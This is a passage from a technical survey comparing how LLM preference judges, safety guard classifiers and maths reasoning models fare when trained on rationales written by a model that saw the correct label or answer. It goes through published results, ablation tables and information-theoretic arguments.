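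A version of Con-J trained to give only a verdict did about as well as the full judge on the in-house tests. This fits early commitment, since a rationale that only defends a choice already made shouldn't improve accuracy.

A second experiment fits this account less well. Ye and colleagues padded the preferred answers in a maths training set with a summary that added no information, so that length predicted the label. After training on fully padded data, the judge that wrote rationales and the verdict-only judge were both over 99% accurate on the training set. On ordinary test pairs where the better answer was shorter, the judge with rationales scored 58.7% and the verdict-only judge 47.1%. Writing a rationale gave some protection against the length cue, even though many of the training rationales came from hinted prompts.

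Con-J seems to resist bias partly by keeping abilities the base model already had, which heavier training could have erased. In a related test with a bias in writing style, Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with a scalar model. The untrained Qwen model was already right 85.6% of the time on the items where Con-J did better, compared with 49.8% on the items where Con-J did worse.

### GRAM-R²: a model trained to justify labels

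*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest use of hinted rationales. Its main judge starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model that Mahan and colleagues used, and is trained only by SFT. A separate model, which Wang and colleagues call a preference-proving model, wrote most of the judge's training rationales. It was given the prompt, both answers and the label, but no reference solution.

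Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as the writer, using about 40,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human-written feedback and comparisons. They then built the judge in three steps.

1. The writer produced rationales for 1 million labelled pairs, and the judge trained on them.
2. The judge chose a winner for each of 500,000 unlabelled pairs, the writer justified those choices, and the judge was retrained on all the text so far. This step ran three times, with new pairs each time.
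3. The judge trained briefly on the human rationales in HelpSteer3.

In step 2, the label in the writer's prompt is the judge's own prediction, so it adds no outside information about which answer is better. If the prediction is wrong, the writer produces a rationale for the wrong answer. To limit this, Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over several predictions and kept only the most confident ones.

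The order of the text may matter more. The writer begins by stating that it will justify the selected response. A fixed rule then converts its output into an ordinary rationale that describes response A, then response B, and then names the winner. The judge therefore learns from hinted text in which the conclusion comes last. If committing to a verdict early was the main cause of Mahan and colleagues' result, this change should remove much of the harm.

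The writer produces four candidates per pair, and a score selects one:

$$\text{score}(r) = -\frac{\log q(r \mid u, c^\star)}{\log q(r)},$$

where $q$ is the writer, $c^\star$ is the label and $q(r)$ is the probability it gives the rationale with no context. The score favours rationales that are specific to the item. Suppose one candidate has a log-probability of −100 in context and −200 alone, and a generic one has −90 in context and −120 alone. Their scores are −0.50 and −0.75, so the specific one wins. But the score doesn't take into account how likely the judge would be to write the rationale without the label, so it doesn't correct for off-policy text as an importance weight would.

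### GRAM-R²'s results

Wang and colleagues compared the judge with two models trained from the same base on the same million labelled pairs but without rationales. The scores are percentages from a single sample.

| Model | RM-Bench | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 76.0 | 70.2 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Verdict-only | 79.2 | 74.8 | 81.1 | 72.5 | 88.6 | 76.9 |
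| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 81.0 |

The Chat, Math, Code and Safety columns are parts of RM-Bench. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues claim gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points on the benchmark. Those figures match a comparison between GRAM-R²'s score after a vote over 16 samples and the other two models' single-sample scores. With one sample each, the gains are 9.7 and 6.5 points.

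The comparison also favours GRAM-R² because it trained on 1.5 million additional pairs. A version that used the unlabelled pairs but wrote no rationales scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, so the rationales appear to account for about five of the points there. On JudgeBench, nearly all the advantage over the verdict-only model came from the reasoning questions, where the score rose from 69.4% to 83.7%.

Hinted rationales thus made up almost the whole training set of an 8-billion-parameter judge that does well on outside benchmarks. It also did best of the three models when Wang and colleagues used each as the reward model for training a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, the length-adjusted win rates were 13.8% with GRAM-R², 10.2% with the verdict-only model and 7.4% with the scalar one.

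Another ablation comes close to comparing rationalisation with bootstrapping. For the unlabelled pairs, Wang and colleagues replaced the writer's rationales with randomly chosen ones from the judge itself. The RM-Bench score fell from 85.7% to 84.1%, which favours the writer's hinted rationales. But the writer was a larger, specialised model, and each of its rationales was the highest-scoring of four attempts. The judge had also already trained on a million hinted rationales, so its own probably resembled the writer's.

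They also tested how much the choice of writer matters by training a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each writer's rationales. Each writer below saw the label and wrote rationales for the same 100,000 pairs.

| Writer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 72.6 | 71.2 |
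| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 74.8 | 74.4 |

Every writer had the same hint, yet the resulting judges differ by ten points on RM-Bench, so what a writer does with the label evidently matters a great deal. The two strongest general models produced the worst judges, and they were the only writers that relied on a prompt to explain the label, as Mahan and colleagues' rationaliser did. The trained writers had learned from human comparisons how to justify a preference.

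One pair of rows supports the off-policy hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size, but the judge, itself a Llama model, learned more from the Llama writer's text, an advantage of about three points. This advantage doesn't outweigh quality, since the judge learned even more from the larger Qwen writers.

### Gentler training

All three projects trained more gently than Mahan and colleagues did. The table compares their settings for the stage that used hinted text.

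| | Writer | Other text in the mix | Loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge | Probably the judge | None mentioned | SFT | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Unhinted rationales, general instructions | SFT | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Con-J | The judge's base model | Unhinted rationales | DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| GRAM-R² | A trained Qwen3-14B | Human rationales, at the end | SFT | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |

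GRAM-R² is the closest match to the rationalised judge, with the same base model, the same loss and mostly hinted text. However, its learning rate was about one-seventh of the rationalised judge's, its text had a different writer, and the verdict was placed differently. It also trained on a combination of six labelled sources, whereas Mahan and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time. Any of these differences could explain why it generalised.

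The comparison makes it less plausible that showing the label to the writer, or training on another model's text, is enough by itself to make a judge fail out of domain. General drift remains a strong candidate, as does some particular fault in the rationales a model writes when prompted to explain a label.

### What a reference solution adds

For problems with a correct answer, developers can show the writer a reference solution instead of a verdict. One of Con-J's example questions asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 gives 6 and answer 2 gives 5. A writer shown the working $96 / 16 = 6$ can point to the error in answer 2, whereas one shown only that answer 1 is better can praise its layout instead.

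The difference can be put in terms of information. Let $h$ now stand for the hint, and suppose an ideal writer conditions on it by Bayes' rule. The average distance between its rationales and the judge's unhinted ones is then

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(r \mid u, h)\,\|\,p(r \mid u)\big)\big] = I(r; h \mid u) \;\le\; H(h \mid u),$$

where $I$ is the information that the rationale and the hint share, and $H$ measures how uncertain the hint is before anyone sees it. A label with two options has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty. A numerical answer that could equally be any of a thousand values has 6.9, and a full worked solution usually has far more.

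With this extra information, the writer can make true and specific criticisms that it couldn't have worked out from the label. But the rationales can differ much more from what the judge would write unaided. If a rationale states that the height is 6 without showing the division, the judge learns to assert a number it has no way of finding.

Liu and colleagues measured how much a reference helps, but only at test time. They gave the trained DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to each question in PPE Correctness and had it judge the same pairs again.

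| Test | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (coding) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 59.8 | 91.6 |

The judge's accuracy on coding rose from chance to 86.6%. With a reference, its scores were highest on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, where it could match a final answer, and lowest on IFEval, where a good response can take many forms.

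These figures also show why the filter works better with a reference than with a label. A writer given the label can pass by copying it, but a writer given a reference still has to compare it with each answer and may get the comparison wrong. On IFEval, about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong even with the reference, so a filter would have errors to remove. The filter is weaker on multiple-choice questions, because a writer can match the final option and ignore the working.

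*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier judge trained on synthetic rationales for problems with checkable answers. Ye and colleagues say it was trained with SFT on a "Yes" or "No" verdict and a rationale generated by either Gemini 1.0 Pro or an algorithm. An algorithm needs the correct working to construct correct rationales, so it has at least as much information as a writer with a reference solution.

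### Reinforcement learning after a hinted start

In principle, online reinforcement learning can undo habits that a judge picked up from hinted text, because the judge trains on rationales it writes without the label. But like bootstrapping, it discourages shortcuts only where careful checking is more accurate than the shortcuts.

Training can also only reinforce careful rationales if the judge still writes some. Liu and colleagues sampled four rationales per item. If a judge checks the answers in a fifth of its rationales, 59% of such groups contain at least one rationale that does so. If it checks them in only 2%, just 8% of groups do, which leaves little to reinforce. A judge trained for a long time on hinted text alone may therefore be harder to repair than one trained on a mixture of hinted and unhinted text.

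DeepSeek-GRM gives partial evidence. The table shows its average score over the four benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, for two of the ablation's starting points.

| Judging rationales in the SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone brought the judge nearly to the level reached by SFT on rationales. A judge trained on rationales before reinforcement learning finished 1.2 points higher, so the mixture of hinted and unhinted rationales did no lasting net harm. Liu and colleagues don't report also running reinforcement learning from the hinted-only and unhinted-only judges, which would be needed to learn whether it repairs damage from hints.

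Reinforcement learning may have partly corrected the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues had noticed in RewardBench's Reasoning category. The judge's score in that category rose from 79.2% to 83.8%, while no other category changed by more than 1.1 points. Its responses also grew most in Reasoning. But its score on PPE Correctness rose only from 59.6% to 59.8%. If reinforcement learning had restored a general habit of checking answers, it should have helped there too.

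In *Think-RM*, by contrast, the model that wrote the first rationales was not given the label. Reinforcement learning then raised the judge's RewardBench score by 1.0 point, from 85.4% to 86.4%. DeepSeek-GRM gained 1.5 points, from 84.5% to 86.0%. Since the gain is about the same after an unhinted start, DeepSeek-GRM's improvement is not evidence that training repaired damage from hints. *Think-RM*'s Reasoning score barely changed, but that judge had already learned from long reasoning and had less to recover.

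Liu and colleagues tried several strengths for the penalty that keeps the judge close to a reference model during reinforcement learning, and training was most stable with the strongest. With a weak penalty, the judge tended to collapse onto a few parts of the benchmarks, such as Chat in RewardBench. If the reference model is the judge after SFT, as is usual, a strong penalty also preserves any habits the judge learned from the hinted text.

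GRAM-R² used no reinforcement learning but scored higher on RM-Bench than the RM-R1 judges, which Wang and colleagues use as a baseline for reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7%, against 83.9% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. The two projects used different base models and data, so these scores don't show which method is better, but a judge trained on hinted rationales evidently doesn't always need reinforcement learning afterwards to correct it.

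Reinforcement learning most clearly increased DeepSeek-GRM's gain from voting, which for this judge means adding up the scores from several samples. Its average over the benchmarks rose from 67.8% to 67.9% with one random sample and from 69.3% to 70.6% with eight, so the gain from voting rose from 1.5 to 2.7 points. GRAM-R² gained only 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench from a vote over 16 samples. Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge, trained on UltraInteract, gained as little from voting on RewardBench, but it scored 58% there. A judge can therefore gain little from voting and still do well out of domain.

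## Safety classifiers trained on explanations written for a known label

A guard model reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply and labels it safe or unsafe, so that an operator can block harmful text. Some guards reason in writing before or after they give the label. Safety datasets, like preference datasets, usually record a label for each item but no reason for it. GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard, two guards from early 2025, learned from reasons that stronger models wrote after seeing the label. A third guard, RSafe, learned from its own reasoning, which it generated without seeing the label.

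Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct, with 100 being a perfect score.

### GuardReasoner: hinted explanations from GPT-4o

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used rationalisation with a larger model as the writer. They gave GPT-4o a prompt, a chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked it for the reasoning steps in between. The labels state whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. GPT-4o wrote about 461,000 steps for about 128,000 items, two-thirds of them from the WildGuardTrain dataset. The researchers then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce both the reasoning and the labels from an input without the labels.

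A second stage used the guards' own samples. The trained guard answered each item several times, and the researchers kept the items with both right and wrong answers. They paired one of each for DPO and gave each pair the weight

$$\alpha = 1 + \mathrm{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}},\, \gamma),$$

where $k$ counts the samples of each kind and Norm rescales the difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Items that the guard usually gets wrong therefore count for more. In the final version, guards trained on different subsets of the data supplied extra samples.

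| Training of the 8-billion-parameter guard | Average F1 over three tasks |
|---|---|
| SFT on hinted explanations | 83.3 |
| Then DPO on its own samples | 83.6 |
| Then DPO on samples from several guards | 84.0 |

The models had reached most of their final score by the end of the hinted stage. With the 1-billion-parameter model, that stage alone scored 6.3 points higher than training on the same datasets' labels. But these averages weight each benchmark by its size, and about 71% of the test prompts and 61% of the test replies come from datasets whose training splits the researchers used. The DPO stage could therefore have repaired some damage on unfamiliar data without changing the average much.

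### Familiar and held-out benchmarks

GuardReasoner's results relative to WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model that gives labels without reasoning, differ between the two kinds of benchmark. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardTrain, which is also the largest part of GuardReasoner's data.

| Benchmark | GuardReasoner used its training split | GuardReasoner 8B | WildGuard 7B | GPT-4o, reasoning |
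|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | Yes | 78.8 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| Aegis, prompts | Yes | 90.2 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Yes | 89.2 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| WildGuardTest, replies | Yes | 78.2 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| BeaverTails, replies | Yes | 87.6 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | No | 72.0 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | No | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| HarmBench, prompts | No | 91.9 | 98.9 | 82.0 |
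| HarmBench, replies | No | 85.5 | 86.3 | 66.0 |
| XSTest, replies | No | 94.3 | 94.7 | 86.9 |

GuardReasoner leads WildGuard on all five familiar benchmarks, and its simple average across them is 3.0 points higher. It does not lead on any of the held-out benchmarks, where its simple average is 1.7 points lower. SafeRLHF, where GuardReasoner leads by 5.8 points, fits neither group because Liu and colleagues list its training split among their sources but count no examples from it.

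This pattern is in the same direction as the RewardBench result for Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge, but far smaller. Part of the lead on familiar data must come from ToxicChat, Aegis and BeaverTails examples that WildGuard never trained on. The largest deficit on held-out data is on HarmBench's 239 prompts, a small set on which the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 96.3. So training on hinted explanations didn't ruin the guard's performance on new data, but it gave the guard no visible advantage there over a model that writes no reasoning.

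Disputed labels are also common in this field. After three annotators relabelled items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, its average F1 rose from 84.1 to 91.0. Relabelling only these items was bound to favour GuardReasoner, but if the training labels are similarly doubtful, GPT-4o had to write arguments for many labels that a careful reader would reject.

### ThinkGuard: the verdict before the explanation

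*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaMA Guard 3, an existing safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on about 15,000 items from BeaverTails. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the explanations. The paper states that both saw the correct labels, but the prompt it prints has no place for a label and tells the model to make its own judgement of the conversation. One sample output opens with the question of why a conversation "is considered unsafe", which is consistent with the model having seen the label.

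ThinkGuard gives its label before its explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the label at test time. It can only help during training, by changing the weights that produce the label. Wen and colleagues also trained the same guard on labels alone, which is a closer control than WildGuard.

| Guard | BeaverTails (trained on) | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
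| LLaMA Guard 3 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 |
| Trained on labels only | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

Adding explanations lowered the score on BeaverTails by 1.4 points and raised scores on the other three benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points, the reverse of the rationalised judge's result.

Two of the candidate explanations for the rationalised judge's failure are its early commitment to a verdict and its learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. ThinkGuard commits as early as possible and used the same learning rate, but it still transfers, so neither has to cause a collapse. However, ThinkGuard trained on about 60,000 examples, counting repeats, roughly a third as many as three rounds on UltraFeedback. It also began as a guard, so it had less to learn.

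Wen and colleagues also tried putting the explanation before the label. On BeaverTails, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.1%, slightly below the 79.1% of the guard trained on labels alone. Macro F1, which averages over the harm categories, fell from 76.4 to 69.3. With 9,000 training items the differences were smaller, and ordinary F1 was slightly higher with the explanation first. Explanations written for a known label seem to have been more useful as an extra training target than as a way of reaching the verdict. They report no matching test on held-out data, or with explanations from writers who had not seen the label.

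### RSafe: reinforcement learning without a hint

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier without showing it explanations written by others. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of 18 harm categories, told it to reason before answering, and trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 labelled items. For each item, they sampled four responses from the model and rewarded each one partly for following the format and partly for giving the correct label.

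Zheng and colleagues say that all six of their main benchmarks supplied training examples, but their list of training data omits OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. GuardReasoner did not train on these two either, so they allow the fairest comparison of the guards. The figures come from the RSafe paper, which uses a larger XSTest set than GuardReasoner's own evaluation.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest, replies |
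|---|---|---|
| RSafe before reinforcement learning | 75.8 | 37.4 |
| RSafe | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 71.8 | 87.5 |

Each guard performs best in one comparison. RSafe's large gain on XSTest isn't due purely to transfer, because XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Zheng and colleagues added similar requests to the training data. RSafe also uses a different base model and less than a tenth of the data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a hint.

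The RSafe paper tested unseen categories on WildGuardTest's prompts, which come with their own list of harms. With its usual 18 categories, RSafe scored 77.2, level with LlamaGuard. Putting WildGuardTest's list in the prompt instead raised the score to 82.3 without further training. On prompts written to evade detection, the score rose from 66.8 to 71.7, compared with 60.9 for LlamaGuard. The test did not include GuardReasoner, whose training on WildGuardTrain would have made the comparison unfair. None of these results compares hinted and unhinted training on a policy that is new to both guards.

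### Labels that depend on a policy

A maths answer is correct whoever marks it, but a safety label depends on a written policy. For a policy $S$ and a text $x$,

$$x \text{ is unsafe under } S \iff \text{at least one rule } s \in S \text{ is violated by } x.$$

The label "unsafe" doesn't identify which rule was broken. Like a preference label, it carries at most 0.69 nats of information, whereas identifying one of 18 equally likely categories takes 2.9 nats. A writer who sees only the label still has to find the rule, and can cite any rule that sounds plausible. BeaverTails also records the category, which narrows the choice, but a writer can still force a justification for that category.

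In an example from the ThinkGuard paper, a user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the given category combines violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The DeepSeek model first identifies fare evasion as theft, then links it to violence by suggesting that "fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations", although aiding a crime would have been enough to justify the category. A guard trained on this text could learn that petty theft is a form of violence.

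Changing the policy shows whether such a mistake matters. For example, in a request from the Aegis dataset, which Zheng and colleagues also discuss, a user wants to move into an abandoned ski resort lodge to avoid paying rent and asks how to do so safely and unnoticed. The two policies and explanations below are invented.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No help with trespass; no advice likely to cause injury | No advice likely to cause injury |
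| Correct label | Unsafe | Safe |
| Verdict of a guard that looks for trespass | Unsafe | Safe |
| Verdict of a guard that treats any derelict building as an injury risk | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Under policy 1, an explanation about trespass and one about rotten floors both end in the correct label. Rationalisation could produce either, and the bootstrapping filter would keep either. The explanation about rotten floors cites the wrong rule, because the user is asking how to avoid injury, but this error shows up only under policy 2.

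The two methods give different results when the guard trains on both policies. If a bootstrapped guard relies on the rotten floors, it gets policy 2 wrong, so the filter discards that sample and favours the guard's reasoning about trespass. A hinted writer already knows the label and can justify either one. It can call the lodge dangerous when the label is "unsafe" and point to the user's interest in safety when the label is "safe". The guard would then train on two incompatible readings of the same injury rule, each attached to a correct label.

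RSafe's case studies are less clear than this example. In one, a user asks for quotations denying climate change, supposedly from a parallel universe. RSafe classified the request as safe under its usual categories and unsafe under WildGuardTest's, which include "False or Misleading Information". Zheng and colleagues attribute the change to a category missing from the first list, but that list does contain "Misinformation & Manipulation". The change may have come from the wording of the rule rather than its presence.

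### Deleting the rule that decided the case

*LPG* (2026) reports a more systematic version of the two-policy test. For each unsafe item, it deletes only the rules that the item violated, which makes "safe" the correct label. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" on 64% of items, and on 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically for moderation under custom policies, switched to "safe" on only 36%.

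Removing the entire policy cut DynaGuard's F1 from 56.6 to below 6, because it defaulted to "safe". It apparently needs some policy in the prompt, but it often keeps its verdict after the deciding rule is removed. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports success with unfamiliar policies taken from IFEval's instructions, which is compatible with this finding because a guard can learn to detect violations of new rules without learning to stop flagging content when the rule it violated is removed. *LPG* doesn't vary how guards get their training explanations, so the 36% can't be attributed to hints.

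Reasoning seems to help more when the policy changes. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning guards beat guards without reasoning by 3% to 4% on benchmarks with custom policies. Guards trained to reason in one sentence did about as well as guards with full-length reasoning on traditional safety benchmarks, but worse on custom policies. Traditional benchmarks may therefore fail to reveal a loss in reasoning quality.

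Several 2026 papers make the policy part of training. *SingGuard* (2026) shows the guard the same content under different policies and recomputes the label each time, to stop it from linking surface patterns to fixed labels. *RePolicy* (2026) trains the guard to choose the applicable policy from a list with decoys before it reads the requirements and writes a rationale. Supervised training teaches this sequence, and GRPO then rewards both the choice of policy and the final label on the guard's own samples, so a correct label reached through the wrong policy does not earn full credit. *AdaGuard* (2026) also uses supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, with policies of 1 to 100 rules.

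A guard can learn to apply the policies in its training data and still struggle with a different family of policies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training split raised the score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but brought only minor gains on two others.

### The stronger teacher

GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard show that guards trained on explanations written for a known label can still transfer. They can't show how access to the label affected the explanations, because a much stronger model wrote them. GPT-4o may identify a risk that an 8-billion-parameter guard would miss, and its explanation can teach the guard about that risk whether or not GPT-4o was given the label. This benefit could mask any harm from providing the label.

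GuardReasoner averaged 84.1 over its three tasks, while GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, averaged only 78.6, so the teacher's ability doesn't fully explain the guard's performance. The guard must have learned something from the human labels that it would not have learned from GPT-4o's own judgement. But WildGuard, trained without explanations, also beat GPT-4o, at 82.0, so a guard doesn't need hinted explanations to benefit from the labels.

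Good scores also do not establish that the reasoning was useful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a 395-million-parameter classifier, trained on labels alone, that matches much larger reasoning guards at about a hundredth of the running cost. The paper concludes that either current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores, or no one has established that moderation needs reasoning. It also finds that guards' reasoning is often post hoc, written to support a verdict already reached. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) reports that image guards can classify more accurately without describing the image more faithfully.

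As with preference judges, researchers would need explanations from the same writer with and without the label as a hint to isolate the label's effect. They could then train a guard on each set and delete the deciding rule from each test policy. If the hint teaches guards to cite rules that didn't decide the case, the guard trained on hinted explanations should keep flagging more of the cases it flagged before that the edited policy no longer prohibits, even if both guards score equally well under the original policy.

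## Experiments on reasoning models that are shown the answer

Experiments on models that solve maths problems isolate the effect of showing the answer better than the judge and guard papers do. In the most useful ones, the same model writes text with and without the answer in its prompt, so a stronger teacher can't explain the result. Programs can also check the final answers, which makes mistaken labels unlikely.

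### Three ways to use a known answer

A developer who has problems with known answers can use them to train a model in at least three ways.

| Method | Writer of the training text | Role of the answer | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answer-conditioned text | A model that sees the answer | Guides the writing | Every token of the text |
| On-policy self-distillation | The student, without the answer | Informs a teacher that scores the student's text | The teacher's probabilities at every token |
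| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The student, without the answer | Checks the final answer | One reward for the whole response |

Fine-tuning on text written by a model that was shown the answer is rationalisation applied to problem-solving, while outcome-based reinforcement learning is close to bootstrapping. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes without the answer, as in bootstrapping, but learns from a model that has it, as in rationalisation.

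Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the on-policy version for maths.

1. The student reads a problem and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then reads the student's response but writes nothing itself. At each position, it gives probabilities for the next token.
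3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

With $x$ for the problem, $h$ for the solution, $\pi$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, h, r_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Zhao and colleagues average over the tokens of each response instead of summing.

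Self-distillation gives the student something to learn from even when every attempt fails. With GRPO, an outcome-based method, the student learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail. When Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, more than half of the batches reached that state within 100 steps. Self-distillation scored higher after the same number of steps, although its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to 16,000.

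The researchers also noticed that the teacher and student differed far more on a few stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones. They capped each token's contribution because the stylistic tokens would otherwise have dominated training.

### How a solution changes the writing

Many of the tokens on which teacher and student disagree express doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed up to 6.8 times as much on "Hmm" as on an average token. They call putting uncertainty into words *epistemic verbalization*. They argue that a "wait" or "maybe" marks a point where the reasoning could be wrong and keeps other possibilities open, so a model that stops writing such words may settle on a mistake.

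They measured it by counting ten words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. To test this choice, they had GPT-5 extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 solutions by eight models, and the ten words were consistently among the most common. The count is crude, since "check" can introduce a routine step and a model can revise its reasoning without using any of the ten.

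For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then gave the model four versions of the prompt. The first contained only the problem. The second added a full correct solution, including the long thinking before the final write-up. The third added only the write-up, about 640 tokens. The fourth included a response that the model had written earlier while looking at the full solution. The final column below divides their word counts by the response lengths.

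| Added to the problem | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When shown the full solution, the model wrote a seventh as much text, with uncertainty words appearing a third as often. Showing it the write-up instead raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but barely changed the length or the frequency of uncertainty words. A model can therefore benefit from seeing an answer and still reason at length. In this experiment, the model expressed much less doubt only when the prompt also included a detailed path to the answer.

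Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how much information each context $c$ carries about an ideal response $y^*$, which they write as

$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c).$$

This is the reduction in uncertainty about the response once the context is known. The full solution must rank highest, because the other two contexts are derived from it. The paper's argument doesn't show which of those two is more informative, so that part of the ranking is an assumption, though it fits the results.

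When the prompt with the full solution also told the model to reason in full detail and include as much uncertainty as possible, the count rose only from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5.

### Correct solutions as harmful training data

Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the same model in two separate runs, each on 800 of its own correct responses. The model had written one set without help, as in bootstrapping, and the other with the full solution in view, as in rationalisation. They tested both fine-tuned models on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The scores are percentages.

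| Training text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unhinted responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Hinted responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

This experiment comes closest to a controlled test of the hint's effect. The model wrote both sets of responses, and every response reached the correct answer, so neither another model's style nor wrong answers can explain the gap. Training on the unhinted responses changed the model's scores little, while training on the hinted ones cut its score by more than half on both AIME tests.

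The result supports the idea that hinted responses do harm by leaving out uncertainty, but it doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length. The unhinted responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the hinted ones about 2,000. A model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens calculates less as well as expressing less uncertainty. Hinted responses may also skip steps that the model can't reproduce without the solution. Training on short unhinted responses would help separate these effects.

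In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), an audit of self-distillation, Qiu and Agarwal found a smaller decline with text that had passed stricter checks. They gave a teacher a solution, a student's mistaken reasoning and an instruction for repairing it, then kept only corrections that were self-contained and reached the right answer. Students trained on these corrections got better at predicting similar ones but did not reliably recover from their own errors. When the training data consisted only of corrections, average scores on five competitions fell by 7.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

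That experiment was a small pilot with about 100 questions per model, and the untrained models already solved most of the held-out questions. It still suggests that filtering hinted text for correctness, and even for complete reasoning, may not be enough to make it good training data.

### Self-distillation compared with outcome rewards

A student trained by self-distillation never has to imitate a whole hinted response, which might prevent the damage. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained models on DAPO-Math-17k, which has about 14,000 distinct maths problems, using GRPO and SDPO, a self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues. They then tested the models on problems outside the training data, taken from AIME24 and AMC23, the 2024 and 2023 editions of the two competitions.

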